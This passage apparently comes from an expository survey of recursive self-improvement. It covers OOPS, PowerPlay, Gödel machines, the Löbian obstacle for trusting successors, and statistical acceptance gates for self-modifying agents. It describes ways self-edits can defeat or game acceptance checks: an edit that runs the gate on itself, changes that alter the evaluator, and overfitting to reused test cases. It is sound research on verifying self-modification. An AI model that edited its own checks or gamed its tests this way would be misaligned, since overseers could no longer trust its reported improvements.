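Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player can use a third peg, but must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Schmidhuber wanted a single program that would solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

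Starting with 71 basic instructions, OOPS couldn't get beyond three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then added two more instructions and gave it 30 easier tasks first. In each, it had to write a row of 1s followed by an equally long row of 2s. OOPS solved the second to fifth tasks by extending its previous program, which became long and clumsy. At the sixth, it found a short new program that solved all six tasks and also the remaining 24. The search took about 0.3 days.

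OOPS found a general Hanoi solver two to three days later. The solver has ten instructions, and the first three raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier program for 1s and 2s. Several of those instructions were useful here too, so the search found the other seven about 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years. OOPS then used the same program for every puzzle up to 30 disks.

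A program in OOPS can change the probabilities of its own next instructions, so OOPS can improve its search as well as its solutions. But these changes last only while OOPS is testing that program and its extensions. The equal division of time and the rules for testing and freezing programs stay the same.

*From Grind to Grasp (2026)* speaks of a "recursive gain" when a system contributes to building its successor, and the successor then needs less work to achieve another improvement of similar size. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a series of systems. The Hanoi experiment is good evidence for a gain between two kinds of task, but it doesn't show a continuing series of such gains.

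Schmidhuber also helped OOPS by choosing the practice tasks and, before each set, raising the probabilities of the instructions he expected to be useful. OOPS can't invent easier tasks for itself, and he warns that a badly chosen sequence can take longer than attempting the final task directly. OOPS must be able to undo the effects of every test, so a greenhouse agent could use it in a simulation but not with real seedlings.

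### PowerPlay

In Schmidhuber's later PowerPlay framework, from 2011, the agent invents its own tasks. It searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver. In the basic version, it accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the new task and the changed solver succeeds at it while still solving every earlier task.

PowerPlay's search favours tasks and changes that are quick to find and check, and these changes are often small. If the agent tracks which tasks depend on which parts of the solver, it has to retest only those that a change could affect. For example, if only 20 of 1,000 solved tasks use the part being changed, the agent needs 21 tests, including one for the new task, instead of 1,001. Unlike OOPS, PowerPlay can overwrite old code, because the tests check that the agent can still solve earlier tasks.

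This acceptance rule prevents the agent from losing a skill on its list. But it doesn't require the new tasks to be useful, so a greenhouse agent could keep getting better at solving heating problems that never occur. The rule can also block good trade-offs, since it would reject a change that solved 100 important new tasks but broke one trivial old one.

### Searching for proofs

Schmidhuber suggests *Bias-Optimal Proof Search* (BIOPS) as the Gödel machine's initial proof searcher. BIOPS applies Levin search to proof techniques. In round i, it runs each proof technique w for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps and then clears w's working storage. Running a technique again can produce a different proof, because the technique may read new inputs or other parts of the machine that have changed.

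If the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, BIOPS can use OOPS to search for the next rewrite. It freezes the proof technique that justified the first and spends half its time on extensions of that technique. Suppose the technique proved that a faster subroutine in the greenhouse predictor was worth installing. A short extension might prove the same for a faster subroutine in the planner, with a saving like that in the example of three added instructions. Schmidhuber notes that the 8-bias-optimal bound also applies to BIOPS.

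Unlike HSEARCH, a Gödel machine can use its proofs to change its own search. It could prove, for example, that it should test certain proof techniques earlier, and then change their probabilities permanently. It could also add proved theorems to its axioms to shorten later proofs. Schmidhuber expects limited changes like these to be more common than abandoning proof search completely.

He remarks that limited rewrites may often be easier to prove useful than total ones. In his supermarket example, the agent with the empty fridge only has to prove that leaving now is at least as good as staying, because it can plan the rest later.

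The remark is plausible but hasn't been proved. How hard a rewrite is to justify depends on its consequences, which can be large even when the edit is small. If the greenhouse agent changed the weight its planner gives to fuel, it would edit a single number, but the change could affect every heating decision for the rest of the season, and the agent would have to reason about all of them. Replacing a large subroutine with a faster one that gives identical results could be easier to justify.

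### How fast could self-improving search be?

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models self-improvement as a search in which the current program proposes the next one. Each program has its own fixed probabilities of proposing other programs. A proposed program replaces the current one if it scores better. Otherwise, the current program proposes again.

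The score isn't how well a program does its job. It is the expected number of proposals before the process reaches the best program, so lower is better. Wang gives an example with four programs, of which p₁ is the best:

| Program | What it proposes | Expected proposals to reach p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| p₂ | p₁ with probability 0.75, p₃ with 0.25 | 1.33 |
| p₃ | Each of the four with probability 0.25 | 2.67 |
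| p₄ | p₂ with probability 0.58, itself with 0.42 | 3.06 |

If p₃ had to propose p₁ directly, it would need four proposals on average. It needs fewer because it may propose p₂ first, and p₂ is better at finding p₁. The program p₄ never proposes p₁ but can still reach it through p₂.

Wang then simulated sets of 2 to 2²⁰ (about a million) randomly generated programs. The starting program proposed all programs with equal probability, and each of the others could propose only 10 to 100 programs. Each time the number of programs doubled, the expected search time rose by roughly the same amount. A search that kept proposing programs at random would take twice as long after each doubling.

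The six-part greenhouse program illustrates this effect of a good score. Suppose all six parts are wrong, and the agent repeatedly proposes one of the 54 single-part changes at random. If the agent can tell from the score whether a change has corrected a part, it needs about 132 proposals on average to correct all six. It would need about a million if it proposed complete programs at random.

But the agent needs to know the programs' scores. Wang calculated all of them before running the simulations and acknowledges that this took longer than checking every program to find the best one. The simulations therefore show that self-improvement could be fast if an agent already knew which programs were good at finding better ones, but not how it could learn this without so much computation. Wang suggests testing programs on design tasks, but leaves open what happens when these scores are noisy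 or biased.

### Which guarantees survive?

Each way of making the search incremental keeps some guarantees and gives up others:

| Method | What the agent carries over | What it still guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search on edits | Its current program | A bound on the time to find any edit that passes the test | That it will get better at searching |
| Adaptive Levin search with SSA | Instruction probabilities | Near-optimal search for the current probabilities, and a rising reward rate across surviving changes | A fixed bound relative to the original probabilities |
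| OOPS | Frozen code | A fixed bound relative to the original probabilities, and no loss of earlier solutions | That the order of tasks will help |
| PowerPlay | Its solver and a list of solved tasks | No loss of any task on the list | That the new tasks are useful |
| Gödel machine with BIOPS | Its current program and proof techniques | Every rewrite is better than waiting, if the axioms are true | That it will find a rewrite |

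HSEARCH's factor of five may also disappear if the search can change. A Gödel machine could start with HSEARCH as its problem solver, then replace it with a program that earns more reward over the machine's lifetime. The new program might be slower on very large problems the machine will never encounter. This would be an improvement by the machine's utility function, even though Hutter's bound would no longer apply.

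The guarantees for Levin search, OOPS and PowerPlay also depend on tests that the agent can repeat. An agent that gets only one greenhouse season can use these methods in a simulation, but success there doesn't guarantee success with real plants. To judge how a change will affect the real season, the agent has to try it and watch the reward, as SSA does, or prove in advance that it will help.

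## Can an agent trust the program it turns into, and does the size of the change matter?

An agent that approves changes only by proof usually can't prove that it should trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the two programs differ by only one number. The size of the change matters less than whether the successor will act on proofs the agent hasn't seen.

The agent can't get around this by checking its successor's actions one by one, because they depend on too many possible sequences of thermometer readings. And if the old planner could work out every setting the new planner would choose, it could use those settings itself and wouldn't need the new planner. The agent therefore has to examine how its successor chooses, and show that any choice made that way will be good.

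In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport trace this requirement, the *Vingean Principle*, to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent does not want to change it in its later selves, so that it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares creating a successor to delegating work to an employee. The first agent decides exactly what its successor looks like, but the successor may be far more intelligent.

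### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, in T's own language, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem applies to any theory that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway.

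The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory contains both □φ → φ and "not φ", so it proves that T doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows how awkward this is for an agent that may act only on what it has proved. Suppose the agent builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory the agent uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent can't conclude that A is true, even though it knows that the assistant makes no mistakes. It has to get the proof and check every line, already knowing that the proof will pass.

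### How the obstacle arises

Fallenstein and Soares derive the obstacle for an agent with three parts. A *suggester* proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default action. A *verifier* checks the proof in a theory T. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default action, which its *fallback policy* supplies. For the greenhouse, the default might be to leave the heater at 3. An action also determines which program the agent will run next, so self-modification needs no separate rule.

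Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor with the same three parts, whose verifier uses a theory T′. The agent tries to prove that this is acceptable:

1. It proves that if the successor always followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the agent's default action.
2. It reads the successor's code and proves that, whatever the successor observes, it will either follow its fallback or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
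3. It now needs to know that such an action really is at least as good. Let φ(o, a) be the statement that action a is at least as good as the successor's fallback after observation o. The agent needs T to prove, for every o and a, that if T′ proves φ(o, a), then φ(o, a) is true.

If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies to step 3. T can prove what the agent needs only if it also proves φ(o, a) for every observation and every action, which would mean that no action is ever worse than the fallback. This is false for any sensible fallback, so a theory that proves only true statements can't prove it. The agent therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

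The designers used the same argument to approve the first agent. They could do so because they believe that T's theorems are true, but that belief can't be a theorem of T.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around this problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, is to give the successor a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can then complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₆.

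Each handover uses up one level, so an agent that starts with Tₙ can make n handovers. Starting with T₇, for example, it can hand over seven times, first to T₆, then to T₅, and so on down to T₀. A greenhouse agent that hands over every midnight would last a week from T₇. To last a season of 120 nights, it would have to start with T₁₂₀.

They could choose any finite number, since all the levels are consistent if ZFC is consistent with a common extra assumption, that a very large infinite set called a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. But they have to fix the number in advance, and every successor can prove less than its predecessor. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ can't prove. Fallenstein and Soares do not find the solution "particularly satisfactory".

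### The procrastination paradox

T could be written to include an axiom asserting its own reliability, but it would then be inconsistent and would therefore prove every statement, including that a terrible action is a good one.

Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some time, however late, can fail to ever press it. At every step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its program unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it decides to wait. Its situation at the next step is identical, so it waits again, and the same happens at every later step.

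An agent that uses ZFC can't make this argument, because it can't assume that its later proofs will be correct. If its fallback is to press the button, it does so. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a real mistake here, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution must not bring the paradox back. A 2013 system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, has almost the same paradox.

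### Trust that doesn't run out

Fallenstein had already found a more promising sequence of theories, in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end, so an agent can move to the next theory at each handover. All the theories prove only true statements, so no agent using one of them can prove that it will press a button it never presses.

But each theory trusts the next only for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any given ℓ. For example, ψ(ℓ) could be "the greenhouse never falls below 5 °C in the first ℓ hours". A comparison of two programs' total future utility doesn't look like a statement of this form, because each total is an infinite sum. Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it in this form by assuming that the utility at each step is between 0 and 1 and that the discounts are computable. The successor passes if, for every step, its utility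 up to that step plus the most it could gain afterwards is at least the fallback's utility up to that step. They report that this is enough to justify an unlimited series of handovers, but give only an outline of the proof. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapts a similar proof to environments that can be described by a particular kind of cause-and-effect diagram.

Weaver instead keeps one theory for every agent and calls a statement *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. His theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It is consistent if the arithmetic it starts from is true, because nothing in it allows inferring A from "A is assertible". Weaver then adds a rule outside the theory: if A would permit an action, so does "A is assertible". With this rule, the agent can act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

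Trusting a successor to act for itself is harder, because the agent has to approve all the successor's future judgments at once. Weaver lets the first agent act if it can prove that "it is assertible that it is assertible that … the goal will be reached", with κ₁ repetitions. The next agent's condition has one fewer repetition, so its predecessor can approve it. The repetitions never run out because κ₁ has no definite value. Weaver suggests thinking of it as an unspecified, very large number. He admits the solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists.

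He also proves that one reasonable-sounding form of self-trust is impossible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could always go from "this theory proves A(n) for every n" to "A(n) is true for every n". Let A(n) be "proof number n does not end in a contradiction". The theory can show that it proves every A(n). A finite check proves A(n) whenever it is true, and if some proof did end in a contradiction, the theory would prove everything, including A(n). If the theory could then conclude that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

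### The Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. As a result, the machine can't show that a successor using the same theory is reliable, which is the obstacle in its original form. It could accept only successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

The machine also can't prove much about what will happen if it stays as it is. It can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so the unchanged machine might find a faulty proof in favour of the best possible program and adopt it. As long as the machine can't rule this out, it can't use Fallenstein and Soares's method to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than waiting, which the target theorem requires it to prove.

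Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds for any rewrite the machine makes, but the machine may make very few. Some rewrites may have proofs of another kind, though, because Fallenstein and Soares show only that their own method of proof fails for Gödel machines.

### Does a small edit avoid the obstacle?

Suppose the greenhouse agent wants to change only the heat-loss constant in its predictor and leave its theory and verifier untouched. The successor then uses the same theory as the agent, which is the case that Löb's theorem blocks. Fallenstein and Soares treat even "no change" as a rewrite into an identical agent. It is therefore proved within their model that a small edit doesn't avoid the obstacle, as long as the agent has to justify the successor's future decisions by their argument.

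A much larger change can avoid this problem. A successor that only follows a fixed table of heater settings doesn't prove any theorems, so the agent can evaluate the table without trusting another program's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares don't discuss this case, but it follows from their derivation, since step 3 is no longer necessary.

Leaving the verifier untouched still protects the agent in practice. If T's theorems are true, the verifier will reject every false claim, so a bad new suggester can waste time and miss opportunities but can't get a harmful action approved. Designers who believe T's theorems could therefore let the agent rewrite its suggester freely, although the agent can't prove in T that they are right.

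Limiting what an agent can change about itself can also make the problem easier. Weaver suggests allowing a successor to prove theorems but not to act, and notes that for a self-modifying machine this could mean limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite. The machine could then use his rule for assistants, though he doesn't work out a design for such a machine.

A partial edit may have another advantage, though this is an inference from the Gödel machine's worked example, not a published theorem. If the agent can prove that its verifier and suggester will make the same decisions at the same times with or without the new heat-loss constant, the value of those decisions cancels out of the comparison, as it does in that example. The agent then doesn't need to know whether its later proofs will be sound, because an unsound proof would lead to the same mistakes in both cases. A whole-program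 replacement is more likely to change later decisions.

But the cancellation fails if the edit changes how fast the suggester works. And a suggester whose decisions don't depend on the new constant can't take it into account when it proposes the next edit.

Designers could also choose an acceptance rule that requires only a proof that forecasts will be more accurate. The agent then doesn't need to trust its successor's reasoning, but the rule protects only the forecasts, not later decisions.

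### One replacement or many edits?

Under the descending theories, a chain of edits meets the obstacle sooner than a single replacement that makes the same changes. Seven one-line edits to the verifier, made one at a time, take an agent from T₇ to T₀, while a single replacement that makes all seven takes it only to T₆, with six handovers left. Fallenstein and Soares don't make this comparison, but it follows from how they count.

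The count also includes edits unrelated to reasoning. To approve a new heat-loss constant by this method, the agent has to give its successor a weaker theory, so it can't change the constant alone. A night without an edit can also use up a level. If the fallback is to leave the heater at 3 for the rest of the season, an agent that wants to do better tonight and decide again tomorrow has to justify trusting tomorrow's decision-maker, even if its program hasn't changed.

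The endless sequence of theories removes this disadvantage for the statements it covers, so ten edits are as acceptable as one replacement. The agent still has to find ten proofs instead of one.

### When other parts depend on the edited part

If a new subroutine always gives the same outputs as the old one and takes exactly as long, the agent only has to verify the subroutine, because the rest of the program can't behave differently. Otherwise, the agent also has to check how the other parts depended on the old version.

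Suppose the planner chooses only settings with a forecast of 24 °C or less, and the predictor is never wrong by more than one degree, so the greenhouse is guaranteed to stay at or below 25 °C. The agent then installs a faster predictor that can be wrong by up to three degrees. The planner's code hasn't changed, and a proof that it never accepts a forecast above 24 °C is still valid, but the greenhouse can now reach 27 °C.

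Demski and colleagues similarly think that a desirable property rarely tiles in isolation, because the argument that it will last depends on other properties that must also last. In the greenhouse, the temperature limit will last only if every later updater preserves the predictor's accuracy. Their claim is a judgment about how such proofs work, not a theorem, and they conclude that researchers should usually study a complete description of an agent's architecture.

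### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with agents that maximise expected utility and follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what it would observe. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses its complete policy in a single calculation, while one using UDT 1.0 chooses its response to one observation at a time.

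UDT 1.1 provably never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, as long as the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that self-modifies, another produces the same behaviour without self-modifying. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so the agent has no later decision to trust.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open but can have good reason to modify itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second try. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability q, pressing red has an expected value of 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, even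 though pressing green twice would pay more. An agent that chose both responses together would avoid this.

Their main theorem on UDT 1.0 assumes that such coordination problems don't arise, that each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and that no self-modification can force a further one. Under these and some other conditions, the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification, even though it can't predict its own later actions.

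This theorem limits the size of a change, measured by its effect on behaviour rather than the amount of code. Halving the heat-loss constant is a tiny edit, but it could alter the heater setting after thousands of different readings, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. It would cover a thousand new lines of code that affect the response to only one reading. Demski and colleagues think they can relax the limit considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

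The theorem also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption and finds that any error carries over to the result without growing. If the agent undervalues its later choice by up to 0.1 points, it may prefer a self-modification by up to the same amount. For the agent to trust itself fully, this error would have to shrink to zero as it learns, for every modification it could make, and the note doesn't show that this happens.

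*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, offers a way to make such estimates with limited computation. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled. It doesn't have to compute every consequence of its beliefs, but no easily computed betting strategy can keep making money from its mistakes. Some of its properties support reasoning about its own beliefs.

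Demski and colleagues start from this framework but have no tiling theorem for it. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an agent that judges actions by what it would have committed to at the start. The agent's beliefs also change as it thinks, so they have to count as part of what it observes. But a statement listing all its current beliefs is much longer than any statement it currently assigns a probability to. Demski and colleagues describe a possible fix by Sam Eisenstat and conjecture that it will help when combined with further conditions.

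Other researchers change the logic or settle for less certainty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form statements about its own beliefs, and presents two logics that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact verification of a successor with approximate trust over a limited number of steps. The agent would need an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications.

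An agent that gives up proofs still can't have a perfect acceptance rule. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other change, if changes can be arbitrary programs and improvement is judged by what a program does with no limit on its running time. Their counterexample is a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A randomized gate also can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every change.

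This result also applies to small edits, although Moser and colleagues don't put it in terms of size. If the greenhouse program can call its own gate, a few lines added at the top of the planner can make the gate wrong. They run the gate on the edited version and leave the heater off if the gate accepts it. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting some good ones, as a Gödel machine does when its axioms are true. It can also judge a finite list of candidates exactly by running each one for a fixed number of steps, but this covers only their scores within those steps.

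## Do errors add up over many small changes?

Errors can add up even when every change passes a test. A test that is usually right will sometimes accept a useless or harmful change, and some losses are too small to detect. An agent can limit both problems only by collecting more evidence or rejecting more improvements.

### Agents that choose almost perfectly

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, uses the same model but makes the agent slightly imperfect in one of four ways:

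- An *ε-optimizer* makes choices whose expected value is up to ε below the best available.
- A *misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An *ignorant* agent has beliefs about what it will perceive next that are wrong by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent discounts later utility too steeply.

With discount factor γ, an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) from any point on. If a self-modifying agent starts as an ε-optimizer, its program at step t may be worse than its original program by an expected loss of up to:

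min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

Because of discounting, a loss of d points at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × d points at the start. The agent tolerates a loss of ε points at the start, so d can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose the greenhouse agent makes one decision per night, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It can earn at most 10 points. Consider a plan to heat properly for 44 nights and then leave the heater off for good. Measured from night 45, this plan loses all 10 points, but discounted to the first night, the loss is less than 0.1, so the agent may choose it. With γ = 0.99, the agent would have to heat properly for at least 688 nights before it could leave the heater off for good.

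The agent has lost almost nothing by its own discounted utility. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about designers who care about the distant future and discount it only because long-term planning is too hard to compute.

The bound grows with time, not with the number of modifications. In the paper's worst case the agent changes its policy at every step, but a single replacement on night 44 would do as much harm. Even a fixed program could be written to stop heating after that night. The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves therefore holds only if the fixed program is near-optimal after every possible history, not just at the start. Similarly, if every successor were within ε of the best available choice, the loss would never exceed ε.

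Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. A perfect optimizer with wrong knowledge picks only successors that are optimal according to that knowledge, so self-modification adds nothing to the original error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a misaligned agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 of its 10 points, and an ignorant agent loses at most about 1.65. The bound for impatient agents depends on the two discount factors but not on time. If an agent has several of these imperfections, their bounds add up, and only the part due to imperfect choices can grow.

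These are worst-case results for an agent that can change anything about itself and that nobody corrects. They also assume that its beliefs and utilities don't depend on the modifications. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would perform this badly.

### A hundred tests and one error budget

Real agents usually can't calculate how far a choice is from the best one, so they test it. Suppose each useless change has a 5% chance of passing. If the agent tests ten useless changes independently, the probability that at least one passes is about 40%. For 100 changes, it is:

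1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

On average, five of the 100 will pass.

To prevent this, designers can fix a total error budget and split it over the tests. With a budget of 0.05 and 100 tests, each test may pass a useless change with probability 0.0005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of passing any useless change is at most 0.05, even if the tests aren't independent. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, test number k can get 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. These shares start at 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and their sum never exceeds 0.05.

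Smaller shares make later improvements harder to accept. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a number of test cases that is always enough for one simple kind of test:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the average gain per case, α is the test's share of the budget, and β is the accepted risk of missing the improvement. Suppose a change beats the current program in 55% of cases and loses in 45%, so μ = 0.1, and let β = 0.1. The last two columns of the table give Wu and colleagues' results for the same change when the agent can run only 512 cases, one column for the test they used and the other for the best possible test.

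| Attempt | Share of the budget | Cases that are enough | Chance of acceptance with 512 cases | Best possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 2,360 | 24% | 62% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 3,680 | 4.6% | 15% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 4,500 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

At its 40th attempt, an agent needs only about twice as many cases as at its first to accept an improvement of this size. If it can't collect more cases, though, it will reject almost every such improvement by then. The size of the improvement matters even more, because halving the gain quadruples the number of cases needed. If the agent finds the large improvements first, later ones will be harder to accept, whether or not it can collect more cases.

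### What the Statistical Gödel Machine guarantees

Wu and colleagues use such a budget in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. Their system can screen proposed changes by any method. It then freezes one candidate, reserves a share of the budget, and compares the candidate with the current version on new evidence. With a total budget of δ, the probability that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

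With probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true score never falls if four conditions hold. The measure of success must stay the same throughout. Each test's error rate must hold given everything that happened before the test. The system must set each test's share of the error budget before it sees the evidence. The changes must not alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

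A system that rejects every change also satisfies the guarantee. The test compares only the scores of two versions, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem also includes what the machine could gain by continuing to search. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence in each test is suitably limited, the system will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. Their bound on the number of changes is far too large to predict when the system would stop accepting them.

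In one experiment, the system chose among seven settings of a numerical integration method, scored on 36 integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. One rule accepted any change that did better on eight sampled integrals, and in 76.5% of runs it accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes and finished with a success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simpler rule, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level, without an error budget shared across changes, also produced no errors and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. The experiment supports testing changes carefully, but it doesn't show a benefit from sharing the error budget.

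In the simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with errors from almost 4% to under 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were cases of accepting a change that had no effect. When improvements were weakest, the system accepted about 0.3 beneficial changes per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 with separate tests.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier. The system accepted one change, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the next because a gain of 0.4 percentage points on the development images disappeared in the new test. A separate 5% test would also have rejected it. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results, on another image task and a simulated moon landing, as certified improvements.

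### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows some errors but limits the expected share of bad changes among those the agent accepts. Its method, TRUST, makes later tests easier to pass each time the agent accepts a change. With a budget of 0.30 and 30 rounds, the basic rule starts the error level for each test at 0.01 and raises it by 0.01 after each accepted change, so it reaches 0.05 after four. A language model then adjusts the level up or down according to how promising the candidate change looks.

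They tested this on agents that edit their own *harness*, meaning the prompts, memory and control code around a language model. The agents worked on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models and five runs of each combination. The table averages the results over the six combinations, with gains and drops in percentage points:

| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that didn't help | Largest drop along the way |
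|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| A separate test each round (PACE) | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, less strict test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, stricter test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The agent that accepted any change with a higher score made many mistakes, and its average score declined after rapid early gains. But it finished only about one point behind TRUST and did better in two of the six combinations. Over 30 rounds, its good changes outweighed its bad ones. The Statistical Gödel Machine's rules avoided almost all mistakes by rejecting changes.

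### Reusing the same test cases

An error budget works only if each useless change has no more than its allotted chance of passing. That condition can fail if the agent proposes changes after seeing how earlier ones did on the same test cases. Suppose the greenhouse updater always tests on the same 100 recorded days. It may arrive at a planner that suits the odd weather on those days and passes every test without helping next year's plants.

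If the agent lists all 100 candidates before it looks at the test cases, one set of test cases is enough, because the tests don't have to be independent for the budget to hold. If earlier results influence later candidates, the bound has to cover every candidate the agent might have proposed. When the agent learns only whether each change passed, 100 rounds can lead to about 10³⁰ different tests, and splitting the budget over all of them leaves about 4 × 10⁻³² for each.

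This takes fewer test cases than one might expect. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 20,100 reused cases would be enough to accept the 55% improvement with 90% probability. With 100 separate sets, the agent would need about 3,650 new cases for each test, or 365,000 in total. But the smaller number applies only if the agent sees only "passed" or "failed". Seeing exact scores or the cases themselves would give it many more ways to fit the test.

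In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin solve the problem by limiting which predictors the agent can ever reach. They measure the flexibility of a set of predictors by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Suppose the greenhouse agent predicts frost from the sign of a polynomial in one measurement. A polynomial of degree 29 can match any record of 30 nights, even a random one, as long as the measurement is different each night.

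An agent provably has a learning guarantee that holds for every data distribution if and only if the set of all predictors it can reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each program separately isn't enough. A program with a single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can switch from any such program to any other can reach every possible predictor.

Their *Two-Gate* rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these checks:

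- The new predictors belong to a reference set, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.
- The error rate on the validation cases falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the improvement the designers require and ε is a margin for chance.

The margin is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the reference set is within ε of its true error. Errors in measuring the old and new programs can therefore exaggerate an improvement by up to 2ε, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ means a true improvement of at least τ, however often the agent reuses the cases. Because each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, the number of changes is also limited. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the set has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

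The margin can be large. It is proportional to the square root of (K + ln(1/δ))/n, where δ is the allowed risk and n is the number of validation cases. If the constant of proportionality is 1, then with K = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases, a change must lower the measured error by 7.2 percentage points plus τ. The guarantee also requires that the cases be drawn independently from an unchanging distribution and that the designers set the limits before seeing the validation results.

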